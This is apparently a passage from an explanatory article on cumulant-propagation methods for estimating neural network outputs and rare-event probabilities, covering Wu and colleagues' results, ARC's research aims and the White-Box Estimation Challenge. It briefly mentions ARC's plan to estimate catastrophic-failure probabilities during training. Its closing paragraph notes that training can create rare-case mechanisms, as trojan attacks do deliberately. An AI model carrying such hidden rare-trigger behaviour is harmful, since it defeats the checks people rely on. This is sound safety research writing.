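1. Choose the highest order K to track. Start with the inputs, which all have variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
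2. Pass the cumulants through the layer's weighted sums. This step is exact. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
3. Pass them through the activation function. This step is approximate and uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the mean of the output.

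To see where the error comes from, take two neurons whose weighted sums are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. After a ReLU, their covariance is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms.

At ρ = 0.1, the first two terms give 0.0258, which is correct to four decimal places. Two different neurons in a wide random network typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, or 0.06 at 256 neurons per layer, so a few terms are enough. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the same two terms give its variance as 0.330 instead of 0.341, and this error doesn't shrink in wider networks. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate cumulants with repeated neurons separately, using expansions of powers of the activation function. When K is odd, they also keep one number that summarises the next order. Without these two corrections, the method doesn't match sampling as layers get wider.

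Tracking more orders quickly increases the memory and computation required. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order cumulants, before allowing for symmetry. For K ≥ 3, a factorised version of the algorithm stores the highest order more compactly and runs faster by a factor of about n, with the same final output.

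### The gain over sampling

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the factorised algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach the same error. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a tolerance ε² of order 1/n² or smaller, and the result is an average over random weights as n grows.

The experiments used ReLU networks and compared the estimates with averages over 2^34 (about 17 billion) samples. At 256 neurons per layer, the gain over sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations depended heavily on depth.

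| Hidden layers | Factorised algorithms compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling at K = 4 |

These figures count operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

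The results for rare events are more relevant to exact checks. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 3. They ran the K = 3 algorithm on networks with 256 neurons per layer and compared it with drawing 5,695 samples, which takes about as many operations. Sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million. Sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that. The algorithm beat every other method they tried until the probability was almost 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

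They did not test conditional probabilities. If the estimates of P(A and B) and P(A) were each off by up to 30%, their ratio could be anywhere from about half to almost twice the true value.

### Trained, deep and narrow networks

Training breaks the method's main assumption. In a wide random network, the largest departures from a Gaussian are in the low-order cumulants, so the algorithm can drop the rest. The Alignment Research Center expects particular high-order cumulants to matter much more in trained networks. The earlier rule, in which c3 is on when exactly one of c1 and c2 is on, is an extreme example. All its covariances are zero, so a second-order estimate gives a probability of 1/8 that all three are on, but the true probability is 0. A similar rule over 20 variables would show up only in a cumulant of order 20.

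The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a solution, which is to give the estimator advice on which high-order terms to track and update that advice at each step of training. The most developed attempt concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the second layer of weights. In 2025, ARC reported that the advice could hold the coefficients needed to describe such a network as a polynomial. Computing the average output from these coefficients requires summing an infinite series, and ARC had a workable method only for hidden layers far larger than the input.

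Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes to use such methods. Developers would monitor training for new structure, convert it into advice, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate. For now, even small trained models are difficult to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest trained model ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that substantial work on one with 432 parameters had not led to a full understanding. An estimator may not need that much understanding, but these models are millions of times smaller than those ARC ultimately wants to analyse.

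Estimation is harder in deep or narrow networks, even with random weights. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of neurons per layer, and the constant depends on the order K. With 256 neurons per layer, L/n is 1/64 for 4 hidden layers but 1/8 for 32, so raising K by one helps much less in the deeper network. They leave open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or as the tolerance shrinks while the layer width stays fixed.

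The paper's method also needs a formula for the input distribution. The paper lists distributions known only through examples, such as photographs or ordinary text, as another open problem. Sampling already works on these if there are enough examples.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these algorithms. Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, using a limited number of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers said they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

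| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

Contrary to that expectation, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The computing budget was enough for about 65,000 forward passes. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that ran each network on a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. The entry scored about 1.6 × 10^(−7), where lower is better, which was 4.2 times better than a plain sampling reference. A mechanistic entry by Team Puffi, described in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, scored about 1.65 × 10^(−6), roughly ten times worse. Both figures come from the participants.

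The result fits the conjectured error formula, since L/n was four times larger in Phase 1 than in the warm-up. It doesn't rule out a better mechanistic algorithm for deep networks. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. Phase 2 is due to close on 17 October 2026, and a limited literature search found no published results for it. Even a clear win for cumulant methods in Phase 2 wouldn't resolve their weakness in deeper networks.

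### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | An interval that holds with a chosen probability | Rare conditions need too many draws |
| Importance sampling | Correct on average over repeated runs | One run can miss important inputs |
| Mini-bucket elimination | Bounds that always hold | The bounds may be close to 0 and 1 |
| Cumulant propagation | Small average error over wide random networks | No guarantee for a trained network |

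Hoeffding's inequality and mini-bucket bounds apply to the particular network being checked, regardless of its trained weights. A 95% interval from sampling can be wrong, but the person running the check chooses how often, and going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence takes only about four times as many samples. Mini-bucket bounds are never wrong, apart from rounding errors. Like branch-and-bound intervals, they are least informative for a conditional probability when the condition is rare.

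Importance sampling gives stronger evidence that an event is common than that it is rare. Its estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. A comparable upper bound requires further assumptions, because a run can miss most of the inputs that trigger the event and give an estimate that is far too low, often with no sign of a problem.

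The guarantee for cumulant propagation applies to the average error over random networks. If the mean squared error is ε², at most 1% of these networks can have an error above 10ε, but the theorem gives no way to identify them. It also leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't give an error bar for a layer of 256 neurons. Evidence about the method's accuracy at that size comes from comparing its estimates with results from billions of samples.

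We could make the same comparison for a trained network when the event is common enough to sample. The method would be most useful for events too rare to sample, but agreement on common events does not show that it is accurate on rare ones. Training may have created a mechanism that affects only the rare cases, as a trojan attack does deliberately.
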